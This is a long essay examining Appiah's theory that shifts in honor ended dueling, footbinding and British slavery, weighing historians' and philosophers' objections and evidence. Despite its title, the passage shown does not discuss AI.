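# Appiah's The Honor Code and sudden moral revolutions as a model for attitudes to AI

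## What does Appiah mean by honor, and how does he say it changes moral practice?

A moral revolution is a large change in a society's moral beliefs and in the behavior that goes with them. Philosophers modeled the idea on the scientific revolution, and since 2000 they have produced a small literature on how such changes happen. In *The Honor Code*, Kwame Anthony Appiah (2010) examines three customs that have disappeared: the duel among British gentlemen, the binding of girls' feet in China to keep them tiny, and slavery in Britain's Atlantic colonies. He concludes that changing ideas of honor did much to end all three. Although Appiah did not have artificial intelligence in mind, his theory is general. If it holds, it ought to apply to possible future changes, such as one in how people treat AI systems.

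Appiah was struck by how old the arguments against the three customs were. Dueling was illegal in Britain, the churches condemned it, and anyone could see that a duel shows who is the better or luckier shot, not who is right. Chinese critics had objected to the pain of footbinding for centuries, and emperors had tried to prohibit it. Quakers had made the Christian case against slavery long before Parliament acted. So he reasons that people can't have given these customs up because they were "bowled over by new moral arguments." He added in an interview with Julian Baggini, The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour*, that people often had no answer to the old arguments, except that this was what they did and they couldn't stop. He argues that honor kept them following these customs.

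### A volunteer firefighter and her town

Appiah uses "honor" to mean an entitlement to respect under some shared code. The entitlement is the most important part, because people can receive respect they don't deserve. Appiah remarked in a radio interview, The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Honor and Moral Revolutions* (2010), that the fraudster Bernard Madoff got a great deal of respect by giving stolen money to charity, though he had no right to that respect. An honorable person wants both to be respected and to deserve it.

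In the 2013 Carnegie Council lecture *Citizenship Within and Across Nations*, Appiah describes learning that a neighbor belongs to the volunteer fire service and seeing her in a new light. Her case, with a few invented details, can illustrate the rest of his vocabulary. The volunteers' rules, such as turning out when the alarm goes and never leaving a colleague inside, form an honor code, which tells the members of a group what they must do to gain or keep the respect of the others. The people who share the code, and whose respect counts for her, are her honor world. As a volunteer in good standing, she is entitled to recognition respect, the same basic regard as every other volunteer, however gifted or clumsy. Esteem, which philosophers also call appraisal respect, comes in degrees, and she will get more of it than her colleagues if she carries two children out of a burning house. If the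 government sends her crew abroad after an earthquake, people at home will feel proud if the crew works heroically and ashamed if it loots, even though they took no part themselves. They share in national honor, the standing of their nation in the eyes of others.

The same honor code can require different things of different people. Appiah explains in his Carnegie Council lecture that a gentleman in eighteenth-century England had to accept a challenge from another gentleman, but was supposed to answer a challenge from a man of lower rank with a horsewhip. Ladies acknowledged the same code but did not fight duels. Social identity therefore determines what the code requires of a person. In Appiah's theory, it also lets people share in the pride or shame that others of the same identity have earned.

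### How a practice loses its honor

An honor code can tie a practice to respect. A gentleman who declines a duel loses his standing, and a well-born girl with unbound feet can't find a husband. Even when critics show that the practice is wrong and many people agree, the tie survives, because anyone who acted on the critics' advice would still lose respect. On Appiah's account, the tie breaks when the honor world changes, either because new people join it or because its members begin to care about the opinion of outsiders they used to ignore. This new audience responds to the practice with contempt or laughter, so the wish for respect that had kept the practice going now leads people to abandon it.

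The three cases reach this point in different ways. As Britain grew more democratic, dueling stopped winning gentlemen respect, though they did not argue that it disgraced them as a class. Chinese reformers did argue that footbinding disgraced their nation. British workers, who owned no slaves, came to see slavery as an insult to themselves, because it treated manual labor as a mark of dishonor.

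The old moral arguments against a practice are necessary to Appiah's mechanism, though they are not enough to set it off. He told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that shaming works only on people who accept, at some level, that they are doing wrong, and that otherwise it can make things worse. His example, which he gives at more length in the Carnegie Council lecture, is a campaign that the Church of Scotland began in 1929 against female genital cutting among the Kikuyu in colonial Kenya. Large numbers of Kikuyu left the church, the leading anti-colonial organization defended the custom, and a practice that Appiah thinks was dying out became a symbol of national identity. The theory's reach is therefore limited, because an appeal to honor won't work where most people see nothing wrong in what they do.

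### Why honor and morality come apart

Appiah uses "ethics" in Aristotle's sense, for the study of what makes a life go well, and "morality" for the part of ethics that concerns what we owe to other people. Respect helps a life go well, so honor belongs to ethics. But he places it outside morality, since a code of honor can support a good act, a murder, or something morally neutral, such as winning an academic prize. He needs this separation because if honor were part of morality, it would be hard to explain why moral arguments left it untouched for so long.

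Two reviewers of *The Honor Code* question Appiah's separation of honor from morality. Jeremy Fischer (2011) finds it puzzling that Appiah calls them separate systems and then says that the wrongness of honor killing is essential to explaining why it is shameful. Dan Demetriou (2013), writing in *Mind*, argues that Appiah's own definitions undermine the separation, because if you have a right to respect, then I owe it to you, and what we owe to others is what Appiah calls moral.

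Demetriou's argument seems sound as a point about classification, but the mechanism requires only that people can recognize a practice as wrong by their religion or their law and still feel bound to it. Whether people do this is a factual question, and John Danaher doubts that it happens often in *What causes moral change?*, a 2019 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He suspects that most people who live by an honor code already consider it moral, or feel torn between two moral duties.

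### Honor killing in Pakistan

The best evidence against Danaher's doubt comes from the book's only ongoing case. In April 1999 a gunman shot Samia Sarwar, a 29-year-old law student, in her lawyer's office in Lahore. Her mother had brought him there. Sarwar wanted to divorce an abusive husband who had left her life long before. The law allowed it, but her parents, a leading businessman and a doctor from Peshawar, believed the family would lose its *ghairat*, or honor, if she did. Only four senators supported a resolution condemning the family. By the time Appiah wrote, no court had convicted anyone.

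Killing her was a crime under Pakistani law, and interpreters of Islam almost universally reject honor killing. People who sympathize with the killers can know this. In an interview Appiah reports, a mullah in Islamabad told the researcher Amir Jafri that the sight of women without full veils made him want to cut them to bits. When Jafri asked whether that was consistent with Islam, the mullah blushed, fell silent, and conceded that Islam does not allow it, but said that sometimes you have to do it to set an example. When a passenger told a Pashtun taxi driver that Islam requires education for women as well as men, the driver agreed and asked, "who cares about Islam when it comes to *ghairat*?" These two anecdotes show people who feel the demands of the honor code as separate from those of their religion, though they don't establish how common the attitude is.

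Legal reform had not done much by then. The murder law treated a killing as an offense against the victim's family, who could forgive the killer. In honor killings, the family had often arranged the death. Sarwar's brother, as her heir, waived the penalty for his own parents. A 2004 act set minimum sentences for honor killing but left that loophole open.

Here Appiah turns from explaining the past to recommending that people keep honor but change what earns it. He follows Asma Jahangir, a Pakistani human rights lawyer, who asked after the murder, "What sort of honor is it to open fire on an unarmed woman?" He also borrows two strategies from his historical cases. In collective shaming, citizens point out to their compatriots that a practice is losing the nation respect abroad. He advises them to criticize Pakistan for failing to live up to its own Muslim ideals and to treat Islam as an ally.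 Symbolic affiliation means recruiting people whom the practice insults by implication, such as women's organizations in other countries, which see honor killing as a judgment on the worth of all women. In *Using Honor to End Honor Killings*, he told Big Think that he predicted a tipping point after which the act would bring shame on the killer, and admitted to being "a bit of a Pollyanna."

All this is a proposal, so it isn't evidence for the theory. It also faces a difficulty that Appiah records. Peshawar's chamber of commerce, whose president was Sarwar's father, also appealed to national honor when it attacked Jahangir and Sarwar's lawyer for damaging the country's image abroad.

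### Is it honor or only reputation?

Someone who cares only about reputation can protect it by silencing critics, which is what the chamber of commerce wanted. Sharon Krause (2011), in her review *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, thinks that Appiah's historical cases mostly show this concern for reputation alone. She argues that this motive isn't honor, which she understands, as Appiah himself seems to, as a wish for public recognition joined with the self-respect that comes from living up to a principled code. In his account of how footbinding ended, she finds a great deal about China's embarrassment before foreigners and almost nothing about principle.

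Appiah's best reply is that the Chinese scholars who led the reform wanted to deserve the world's respect. He told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that foreigners' contempt hurt them because they thought it justified, and that it would not have troubled them if it had been for something they saw no fault in. In an essay on civic honor, he likewise writes that a sense of honor is "much more than a mere concern for your reputation," because it operates even when nobody is watching.

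This settles what Appiah means by honor, but it does less to show that honor in this full sense moved anyone in particular. Kang Youwei, the scholar at the center of the footbinding story, refused to bind his own daughters' feet, which dismayed his family. A man guarding his reputation among his neighbors would hardly have done that. But Kang also remembered his sisters' pain, according to the Carnegie Council lecture, so his motive may have been pity. Krause's objection therefore still holds as a complaint about evidence. It matters in practice because reform that rests on reputation should change only the conduct outsiders can see, while reform that rests on honor should change private conduct too.

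### Is the thesis trivial?

Danaher's main worry is that the theory may explain very little. People obviously care what their peers think of them, so learning that a practice ended when peers stopped admiring it doesn't tell us much unless we can also say what kinds of thing honor tends to attach to. If honor attaches to things arbitrarily, the theory can redescribe a moral revolution afterwards but is no help beforehand.

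He supplies part of the answer himself. Even without a law of what counts as honorable, the theory offers reformers several strategies. They can try to make moral conduct a source of honor, show from inside a code that it already condemns the practice, or widen the honor world to include people with a better code. It also implies that reformers shouldn't rely on argument or legislation alone. The thesis isn't trivial, because this advice could turn out to be wrong.

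Demetriou criticizes Appiah for treating an honor code as whatever a group happens to respect. He suspects that honor has some content of its own, requiring that opponents be equals and fight fairly, and that prestige follow performance regardless of race or sex. Jahangir's question has force because the victim was unarmed. If Demetriou is right, we can predict a little about which practices honor can turn against: those in which the strong prey on people who can't fight back. Nobody has tested this idea across cases, and the long history of codes that honored the strong for preying on the weak counts against it. Demetriou also doubts that honor is special. He suggests that one could write a similar book about how moral revolutions stall until religious feeling supports them. Appiah conceded to The Philosophers' Magazine that he might be "slightly overstating the case," because he was writing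 against a default view that gave honor no role.

### How fast is a revolution?

Appiah defines a revolution as "a large change in a small time," and insists that behavior must change along with sentiment. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, contrasts him with three philosophers who drop the time limit. Robert Baker allows many generations to pass between someone having a revolutionary idea and the community changing its behavior. Nigel Pleasants thinks that revolutionary change is often slow and piecemeal, and Philip Kitcher says the same of some of the standard examples. For these writers, the depth of the change matters more than its pace. In Baker's version, what people once praised or accepted becomes deplorable, or the reverse.

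Klenk and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right about different stages of the same process. Decades of criticism and activism can precede a sudden change in behavior. Missionaries began campaigning against footbinding in the 1860s, for instance, but the elite began to give it up only after 1900. This suggestion resolves much of the disagreement, but using the theory for forecasting remains a problem. Appiah calls the speed of his three cases striking, yet he had defined revolutions as fast before he looked for examples. We can't infer from three cases chosen this way how often moral change is quick, or how many campaigns are still in the slow stage and will never leave it.

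### Three models of the cause

In their survey, Klenk and colleagues find at least three models of what causes a moral revolution. In Appiah's model, the cause is honor. In the model that Baker defends most fully, it is reformers who run into a case that the accepted morality can't handle, change their minds through reasoning or something like an epiphany, and set out to change everyone else's. Their material or political interests don't explain what they do. The third model, which philosophers have yet to work out, would borrow from studies of political and industrial revolutions and give the main role to economic, political and technological conditions. Parts of it already exist. Baker himself argues that the stethoscope and the microscope helped to turn American opinion against abortion in the nineteenth century. Cecilie Eriksen, whose work the survey also covers, doubts that any one model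 will fit all cases. All the writers surveyed agree that rational argument is never enough on its own.

The models overlap. When The Kojo Nnamdi Show asked Appiah about the end of the duel, he pointed to two political conditions, the widening of the vote and the decline of the aristocracy, and presented ridicule as their result. Honor may then be the last in a series of causes that begins with political change. To test whether it is a cause at all, one has to check whether shame came before people began to give up the practice or only afterward, and whether the practice also declined where nobody had made it shameful.

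## Did changes in honor end dueling and footbinding?

Dueling is the easier case to check, because duels left letters, newspaper reports and trial records. Appiah opens his book with the 1829 duel between the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, and the Earl of Winchilsea. They had quarreled over political rights for Catholics, and Winchilsea had publicly accused the duke of dishonesty and refused to apologize. They met at dawn on Battersea Fields, near London. Wellington fired first and missed. Country Life says he aimed wide on purpose, but the historian David Brion Davis, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, considers his intention unclear. Winchilsea then fired into the air. According to the historian Penelope Corfield's *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling* (2019), the duke went straight to Windsor to reassure the king that the government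 still had a leader.

Davis points out that if Wellington had killed the earl, he would have faced trial in the House of Lords and at the very least would have had to resign. He ran that risk to defend his honor as a gentleman. Yet some critics told him the duel was beneath his dignity, and cartoonists mocked it. In the 1840s, a later prime minister, Robert Peel, immediately refused a challenge to a duel and called such behavior "childish" as well as wrong.

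### Who made the duel ridiculous?

In *The Life of Honor*, Appiah (2012) draws on the historian V. G. Kiernan to explain the change. In the early nineteenth century the aristocracy was losing its central place in public life to businessmen and professional officials. These men wanted to reform Parliament, and they regarded dueling as an aristocratic pretension. Some of them also fought duels, so dueling no longer served as a mark of rank. Francis Bacon had told a court in 1614 that men of quality would drop the duel once barber-surgeons and butchers adopted it. In 1859 the Liberal politician Richard Cobden recalled that the upper classes had found dueling "very infamous" after some linen drapers' assistants went out one Sunday morning to fight duels. Mockery in the press then ended the practice. In 1852 the two members of Parliament for Canterbury fought what people often call the last duel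 in England, after sharing the only cab at the station with their seconds. The *Times* made fun of them, and a contemporary concluded that ridicule had done more than morality to kill dueling.

Much of this testimony comes too late to establish cause and effect. Cobden told his story after the custom had disappeared, and the Canterbury duel was funny partly because hardly anyone dueled any more. Ridicule also began long before the decline. Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals* got laughs out of a reluctant duelist in 1775, and gentlemen kept dueling for about seventy more years. Appiah can answer that a cheap popular press later spread the ridicule to a public whose opinion had begun to matter. But Kiernan's book is weak evidence for the part of this argument about class. In *The point of it all*, her review of the book for the London Review of Books, Linda Colley found that his reliance on literary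 sources had produced a study of mentalities, with less about class than she expected.

In *The taming of the duel*, Shoemaker (2002) collected accounts of 236 London duels and compared the men who fought between 1660 and 1724 with those who fought between 1775 and 1800. The middle-class share had risen, but the great majority were still noblemen, gentry and military officers. He concludes that middle-class duelists had no significant effect on the custom. However, his figures stop in 1800, and Appiah places the influx of tradesmen and professionals in the decades after that. So the figures show that the duel was still socially exclusive at the end of the eighteenth century, but not whether it remained so.

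Shoemaker's own explanation begins with a gentler ideal of manhood. During the eighteenth century people came to expect a gentleman to control his anger and consider other people's feelings, and dueling changed accordingly. Swords killed 22 percent of the duelists in his sample and pistols only 7 percent, according to Corfield's summary of his figures. Pistols were becoming more accurate, but custom forbade careful aiming, and the seconds, who had once joined in the fighting, now tried to make peace. A duelist no longer had to beat his opponent, only to stand still while the other man fired. Men with a grievance could also sue, or publish their side in a newspaper. After a duel, a brawl and several court cases against the same lieutenant, a Colonel McCarthy announced in the *Times* that he would rest his case on "the public judgement."

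Ordinary Londoners helped push dueling out of public view by interfering with it. Servants hid challenges, and passersby knocked swords aside. When two Americans fought in Hyde Park in 1796, bathers, several of them naked, ran from the Serpentine to stop the duel but arrived too late to save one of the men.

The historians Kiernan and Shoemaker both leave room for honor in explaining the decline of dueling, but they give it different roles. Appiah, building on Kiernan, argues that the audience for gentlemen's conduct grew and that the newcomers laughed at dueling. Shoemaker argues that the audience that admired duelists shrank, and that many gentlemen came to see honor as a matter of conscience that needed no public display. Shoemaker has better evidence for the period he covers, but it is hard to explain the end of dueling from his account, since he also thinks the custom was still thriving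 in 1800.

Shoemaker attributes the end of dueling itself to law and army policy. Judges' attitudes hardened, and the law of libel and the military code changed. Officers had been among the keenest duelists, because their comrades refused to speak to a man who declined a challenge. Then the army stopped paying pensions to the widows of officers killed in duels, so an officer could decline out of concern for his wife. The historian Antony Simpson, whom Shoemaker quotes, was struck by how quickly men used this excuse, and inferred that many had disliked dueling all along. If so, the state ended dueling partly by giving gentlemen an honorable reason to refuse, which Appiah's account of ridicule leaves out.

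*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) argues that Appiah also overlooked the effect of the switch from swords to pistols. Sword duels favored men who had learned to fence as boys, which few outside the aristocracy had done. Pistols were easier to get, and almost anyone could learn to fire one. Middle-class men could therefore take up dueling, and it lost prestige because they did. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge that Shoemaker rejects this explanation for the loss of prestige, but note that his own data show the share of non-gentlemen rising.

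Judging by the dates, the pistol probably played at most a minor part in ending English dueling. It was the usual weapon by the 1760s, and a generation later most duelists were still gentlemen. Men in France and Germany also had pistols, and they kept dueling into the twentieth century. Shoemaker suggests that pistols may even have prolonged dueling in England by making duels less deadly.

### Kang Youwei and the nation's shame

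Like Simpson's duelists, some Chinese followed their custom reluctantly. A missionary reported in 1865 that they thought footbinding useless but felt obliged to do it so that their daughters could marry properly. Mothers usually began when a girl was about six, bending her four smaller toes under the foot and bandaging it tightly. The worst of the pain lasted for years. The Manchu emperors tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 with severe penalties, but failed.

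Appiah argues that China's educated elite turned against footbinding because foreigners had humiliated their country. China had lost one war after another since the 1840s, and in 1895 Japan defeated its navy. Kang Youwei, a reformer who had refused to bind his own daughters' feet, petitioned the emperor in 1898 to ban the practice. "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding," he wrote. The petition begins and ends with foreigners' mockery, which is why Appiah reads it as an appeal to national honor. In between, though, Kang argues that women with bound feet bear weak children and that China therefore raises weak soldiers. Davis considers this argument new and important, which is a problem for Appiah's claim that the case against footbinding had been familiar for centuries.

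The campaign against footbinding began before Kang's appeal. Missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874, for their converts. Western women in Shanghai started the Natural Foot Society in 1895 to reach the non-Christian elite. A Chinese society followed in 1897 and eventually had 300,000 members. In 1902 the imperial government issued an edict urging people to stop, but according to Davis, Kang's memorandum had nothing to do with it. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) gives 1912 as the year the republican government banned the practice. Davis gives 1911, but the Republic began only in 1912.

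Mackie is also a source for the figures often used to show how fast footbinding collapsed. He reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural district 125 miles south of Beijing, 99 percent of the population was bound in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919. Those years are almost certainly years of birth, because most of the women of 1899 were still alive twenty years later and their feet would still have been deformed. The figures go back to a 1929 survey that sorted women by age and, according to EncycloSearch, found the custom almost universal among those over forty. A *New York Times* article quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society* likewise refers to women born before 1890 and after 1919.

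If mothers began binding their daughters' feet at about six, footbinding in Tinghsien collapsed between roughly 1905 and 1925, which is still very fast. (The youngest girls in the survey had not yet reached that age, so the figure of zero for them is slightly less certain.) The collapse came after the societies, the edict and most of the campaign, as Appiah's explanation requires, but machine-made thread was spreading through China in the same years.

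### Why parents had to stop together

Mackie explains the speed with a theory of conventions. A convention is a practice that each person follows because everyone else does, like driving on one side of the road. Swedes could not have switched from driving on the left to the right one at a time, however good their reasons, so in 1967 they all switched on the same morning. Chinese parents had a similar problem. They bound their daughters' feet because they believed men wouldn't marry women with natural feet, whom people suspected of being unfaithful. Any family that stopped alone would have given up its daughter's chance to marry.

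In response, members of the societies pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. An invented example shows why the second promise matters. Suppose a district has 100 families, each with a son and a daughter. A good marriage is worth 10 units to a girl's family, and the pain and damaged health from binding subtract 4. A girl's chance of a good marriage rises by two percentage points for each family whose son would accept her, reaching 100% at fifty families. Sons of families that have pledged accept only girls with natural feet, and all other sons accept only girls with bound feet.

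| Families that have pledged | Expected value of natural feet | Expected value of bound feet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 8 | 6 |
| 60 | 10 | 4 |

At the start every family binds and gets 6, although each would get 10 if they all stopped together. If only twenty families pledge to stop, they do worse than if they had kept binding, because their daughters have too few possible husbands. If more than thirty pledge, they do better. Once forty have pledged, even a family that has never cared about the campaign does better by leaving its daughter's feet alone, and each family that joins makes the choice easier for the next. If the forty had made a promise only about their daughters and not their sons, the value of natural feet would have stayed at zero.

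The example doesn't involve honor, since families need only expect that husbands will be available. The two explanations are still compatible, because something has to bring in the first thirty families, and national shame may have done so. Appiah stresses in Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?* that the societies bound their members to a new norm. But 300,000 members were very few in a country of some 400 million people. Pledges could have tipped the marriage market among the families of officials and merchants in a city, but they can't have done so directly in most villages.

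The anthropologist Melissa Brown doubts that marriage sustained footbinding. She and her colleagues interviewed thousands of elderly women. She told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that about two-thirds had had bound feet at some time and only a third still did when they married, yet 99 percent found husbands. Binding was associated with marrying into a richer family in only two of 28 counties. Mothers mistakenly believed that it helped. These findings are a serious problem for Mackie's theory as an account of footbinding's last decades. They are weaker evidence about its heyday, because half of these women married in 1942 or later, when men had had a generation to get used to natural feet.

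### Thread, cloth and village girls

Some anthropologists think parents bound their daughters' feet to make them work. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates (2017) argue from interviews with 1,800 elderly village women that binding was an effective way to make small girls sit still and spin, weave or do other handwork. They argue that parents had no more reason to bind once factory thread and cloth made this work worthless. They found that the odds of having bound feet were 2.144 times as high among girls who did handwork for income as among other girls.

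Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analyzed a larger, partly overlapping set of interviews with 4,973 women in Sichuan and 2,710 in eleven other inland provinces. Unlike Bossen and Gates, they controlled for county, birth year, family wealth and education. The link with paid handwork weakened but did not vanish. They report that girls who did such work were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet.

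The gap between the studies is modest, even though that figure looks much smaller than 2.144, because the two measure different things. Odds compare the number of girls with bound feet to the number without. The statistical models in Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips imply that the odds for girls with paid handwork were about 1.62 times as high as for other girls outside Sichuan, and 1.65 times as high within it. If 50 in every 100 girls without paid handwork had bound feet, odds 1.62 times as high would mean 62 in 100 among girls with such work, or 1.24 times as many. The 2.144 from Bossen and Gates would mean 68 in 100.

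The published figures for Sichuan seem to conflict. Bossen and Gates report that the odds of having bound feet were 2.519 times as high for girls who did paid handwork as for girls who did not, while Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips report a likelihood only 1.05 times as high. The 1.05 is hard to reconcile with their own model for the province, which puts the odds 1.65 times as high, unless nearly nine in ten girls without paid handwork had bound feet. It probably comes from a cruder comparison, and the model's 1.65 is the better guide. When Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips resampled their data 10,000 times as a check, the link between paid handwork and footbinding held up well in Sichuan but narrowly lost statistical significance in the other provinces.

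Even a solid correlation between footbinding and handwork wouldn't prove that parents bound their daughters' feet for the sake of the work. If they did, girls with bound feet should have spun more thread than other girls. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found no difference among the 137 women with usable records. Outside Sichuan, having a mother with bound feet raised a girl's odds of being bound about sixfold, far more than paid handwork did. That could reflect custom, or the need for someone in the house who knew how to bind feet.

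John Shepherd rejects the economic explanation. In *Footbinding as Fashion* (2019) he treats bound feet as an arbitrary mark of status that families copied from their local superiors, and he credits the campaign and the government's bans with ending the custom. He finds that in Hebei, the province around Beijing, footbinding was no more common where commercial handwork was more intensive, though his data are too coarse to rule out an effect within villages. The interviews give little support to his claim about the bans. Two-thirds of the women who answered had heard of a prohibition as girls, and Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found no connection between having heard of one and having had bound feet, although what a girl had heard is only indirect evidence of what her parents knew. Some women recalled unbinding their feet to avoid a fine and binding them again afterward.

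### Reformers' writings and villagers' memories

The honor and economic explanations rest on evidence about different people. Kang's memorandum and the societies' pamphlets show which arguments persuaded educated reformers, and among them shame came before the change, as Appiah's theory requires. These documents can't show why a farmer's wife in Sichuan didn't bind her daughter's feet. About 87 percent of the women in the combined surveys could not read, and almost none of their mothers had been to school.

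The surveys have the opposite gap, since women from the educated elite make up less than 4 percent of the sample. They also rely on memories of childhood more than half a century old and cover inland districts, where the custom lasted decades longer than in the coastal cities. More than half of the women had had bound feet, though half of them were born in 1924 or later. So the custom did not vanish from China in a single generation, even if it did in some places. Honor explains fairly well why Kang's class turned against footbinding, but there is little sign that it moved most villagers.

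Davis reports that Appiah thinks that once high-status families stopped footbinding, the families below them lost a reason to continue, and the change spread down the social scale as the custom had. Villagers could then have been imitating people who acted from national shame, without hearing about that shame themselves. But new fashions and factory thread reached the villages by the same roads and railways, so their effects are hard to separate. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips see a similar problem on the coast, where cotton mills, campaigners and bans all arrived within a few decades.

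In Taiwan, which Japan ruled from 1895, the state played a much larger part. *What led to the demise of foot binding* describes official campaigns, run with the help of local elites, that persuaded many parents to stop binding their daughters' feet before 1905 but didn't get grown women to unbind their own. In *Footbinding, Industrialization, and Evolutionary Explanation*, Brown attributes the end of the custom there to a ban that the colonial government enforced, something no government in republican China managed to do.

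## Did honor end British slavery?

British planters in the Caribbean gave up slavery because Parliament forced them to, not because their neighbors stopped respecting them. Parliament acted after a campaign of nearly fifty years by people who mostly owned no slaves. With dueling and footbinding, if Appiah is right, honor influenced the people who followed the custom. For slavery, he has to show instead that it influenced the British public.

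### How sudden was it?

The campaign began in 1787, when a small group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade, the shipping of captives from Africa to the Americas. Within a few years, local societies all over the country were petitioning Parliament, and people of different classes and churches were refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves (Wyman-McCarthy 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). In 1792 the House of Commons passed a measure against the trade, but the House of Lords blocked it. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, and the trade stayed legal until 1807. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to emancipate some 800,000 slaves in the colonies, though it required most of them to keep working without pay as "apprentices." Apprenticeship ended in 1838.

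Most abolitionists expected slavery to decline by itself once no new captives arrived, so they had not planned a second step, as the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. When slavery didn't decline, they asked for a register of slaves to stop smuggling, then for milder treatment, then for gradual emancipation, and finally for immediate emancipation. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom, according to the Acton Institute.

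Davis counts from the late 1780s and thinks few moral revolutions were as fast. Earlier starting points are just as defensible. Some Quakers were already questioning slavery in the 1680s, and between 1758 and 1761 the Quakers resolved to rid their society of it. The Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* recounts that in 1772 the judge Lord Mansfield declared slavery illegal in England itself. Historians disagree about how far his ruling went.

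| Starting point | Years to the end of the trade (1807) | Years to the emancipation act (1833) | Years to the end of apprenticeship (1838) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker doubts, 1680s | about 120 | about 150 | about 155 |
| Quaker resolution, 1758 | 49 | 75 | 80 |
| Mansfield's ruling, 1772 | 35 | 61 | 66 |
| London society, 1787 | 20 | 46 | 51 |

Public opinion about the slave trade went from general indifference to mass petitioning in about five years. The law took much longer to change, and enslaved people on the plantations waited even longer to be freed.

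### Honor in the nation, the town and the workshop

Davis reports that Appiah finds honor in three parts of the story of British abolition. The first is national honor, since each side in the American Revolution accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery. Americans who said they were fighting for liberty held hundreds of thousands of slaves. The British, who pointed this out and freed many American slaves, were the world's greatest slave traders. The second is civic pride, which showed when the new industrial towns of the Midlands and the north competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petition. The third, which Appiah considers decisive, is the workers' feeling that slavery insulted them. This feeling grew as they began to demand respect for manual labor. In the final months of the campaign for emancipation, 1.5 million people signed petitions.

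Competition between towns can explain the size of a petition, but not why the towns were petitioning about slavery. Davis places the workers' change of feeling in the later stages of the campaign, so the argument about workers may help explain the abolition of slavery in 1833, but hardly the abolition of the slave trade in 1807. We also can't tell from a signature why someone signed. A weaver might have signed because he felt slavery insulted his trade, or because a preacher had told him about the whippings.

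### Was slavery dying anyway?

Honor would matter much less to the explanation if slavery had already become unprofitable. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it had. In his account, the American War of Independence began an irreversible decline in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Protective duties kept their plantations going but led to overproduction and high sugar prices in Britain, and a country turning to free trade had no reason to keep paying those prices.

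From the 1970s on, Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis rebutted this argument by showing that the British slave system was still growing at the start of the nineteenth century, and that plantation slavery in the Americas reached its greatest economic importance after Britain had left the trade. Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought abolition came close to economic suicide for an important part of the economy. Some economic historians still defend Williams. Wyman-McCarthy thinks the other half of Williams's thesis, about the rise of free-market ideas, has lasted better because it led historians to ask how antislavery was connected to wider social changes.

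The failure of the economic explanation helps Appiah's case, since abolition still needs explaining. Davis doesn't believe benevolence alone explains it, because the politicians who freed the slaves seemed unmoved by the starving Irish, slavery in British India, and children working long hours in mills. He thinks honor explains it partly, "but by no means fully."

### Were the arguments really old?

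Davis's main complaint is that Appiah plays down other causes because he wants honor to be the only one. Davis also disputes Appiah's premise that the moral case against slavery was old, replying that for millennia hardly anyone had made it. Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas accepted slavery, and John Locke, the philosopher of liberty, defended it in the New World. Apart from a few protesters, Quakers owned and traded slaves until about 1760. The first antislavery societies formed from 1775 onward. *Social Movement Lessons from the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) quotes the economic historian Robert Fogel as saying that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years."

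Fogel was exaggerating. The Open University names Jean Bodin in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s as early voices for abolition. Brown told 80,000 Hours that Roman and medieval lawyers had regarded slavery as contrary to nature, and that wherever people wrote defenses of it, somebody must have been questioning it. But he also says that before the eighteenth century critics objected only to particular practices, such as the Spanish crown's enslavement of Native Americans. No movement had yet set out to end slavery everywhere. Europeans had long justified slavery by saying that the slaves were prisoners from a just war whose captors had spared their lives. In the mid-eighteenth century critics also began to treat this as a convenient fiction, and Montesquieu's attack on the legal basis of slavery became especially influential.

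Davis is therefore right that the demand to abolish slavery was new, even though, as Appiah says, people had long been uneasy about it. This weakens Appiah's reason for looking beyond arguments to explain the change, because in the case of slavery the arguments changed too.

Religion also helped end British slavery. Quakers and then Methodists took up the cause, a new culture of compassion made people more sensitive to cruelty, and Wilberforce came to believe that God had given a materialistic England slavery to crusade against. The campaigners could also copy the charitable societies that were already reforming prisons, founding hospitals and caring for abandoned infants, and the movement for a wider vote around the radical politician John Wilkes, which had flooded Parliament with petitions. Davis faults Appiah for overlooking most of this.

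Appiah could answer that he never meant honor to be the only cause. In Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, he says only that honor "can be part of the social mechanism" that gets people to do the right thing. But Harvey (2011), in *Analysing honour*, quotes a much stronger statement of the thesis, that practices disappear "only when they come into conflict with honour." Davis's criticism defeats this stronger version but not the modest one.

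### A quarrel with America

The best support for Appiah comes from *Moral Capital* (2006), in which Brown asks why a movement against the slave trade appeared in the late 1780s, when the trade was flourishing and many Britons had long disliked it. Brown thinks disliking something rarely leads people to act. He told 80,000 Hours that he walks past homeless people on the way to his office in New York, and that he eats a lot of meat though he considers it indefensible. Eighteenth-century Britons saw slavery in much the same way, as an unpleasant part of how the world worked.

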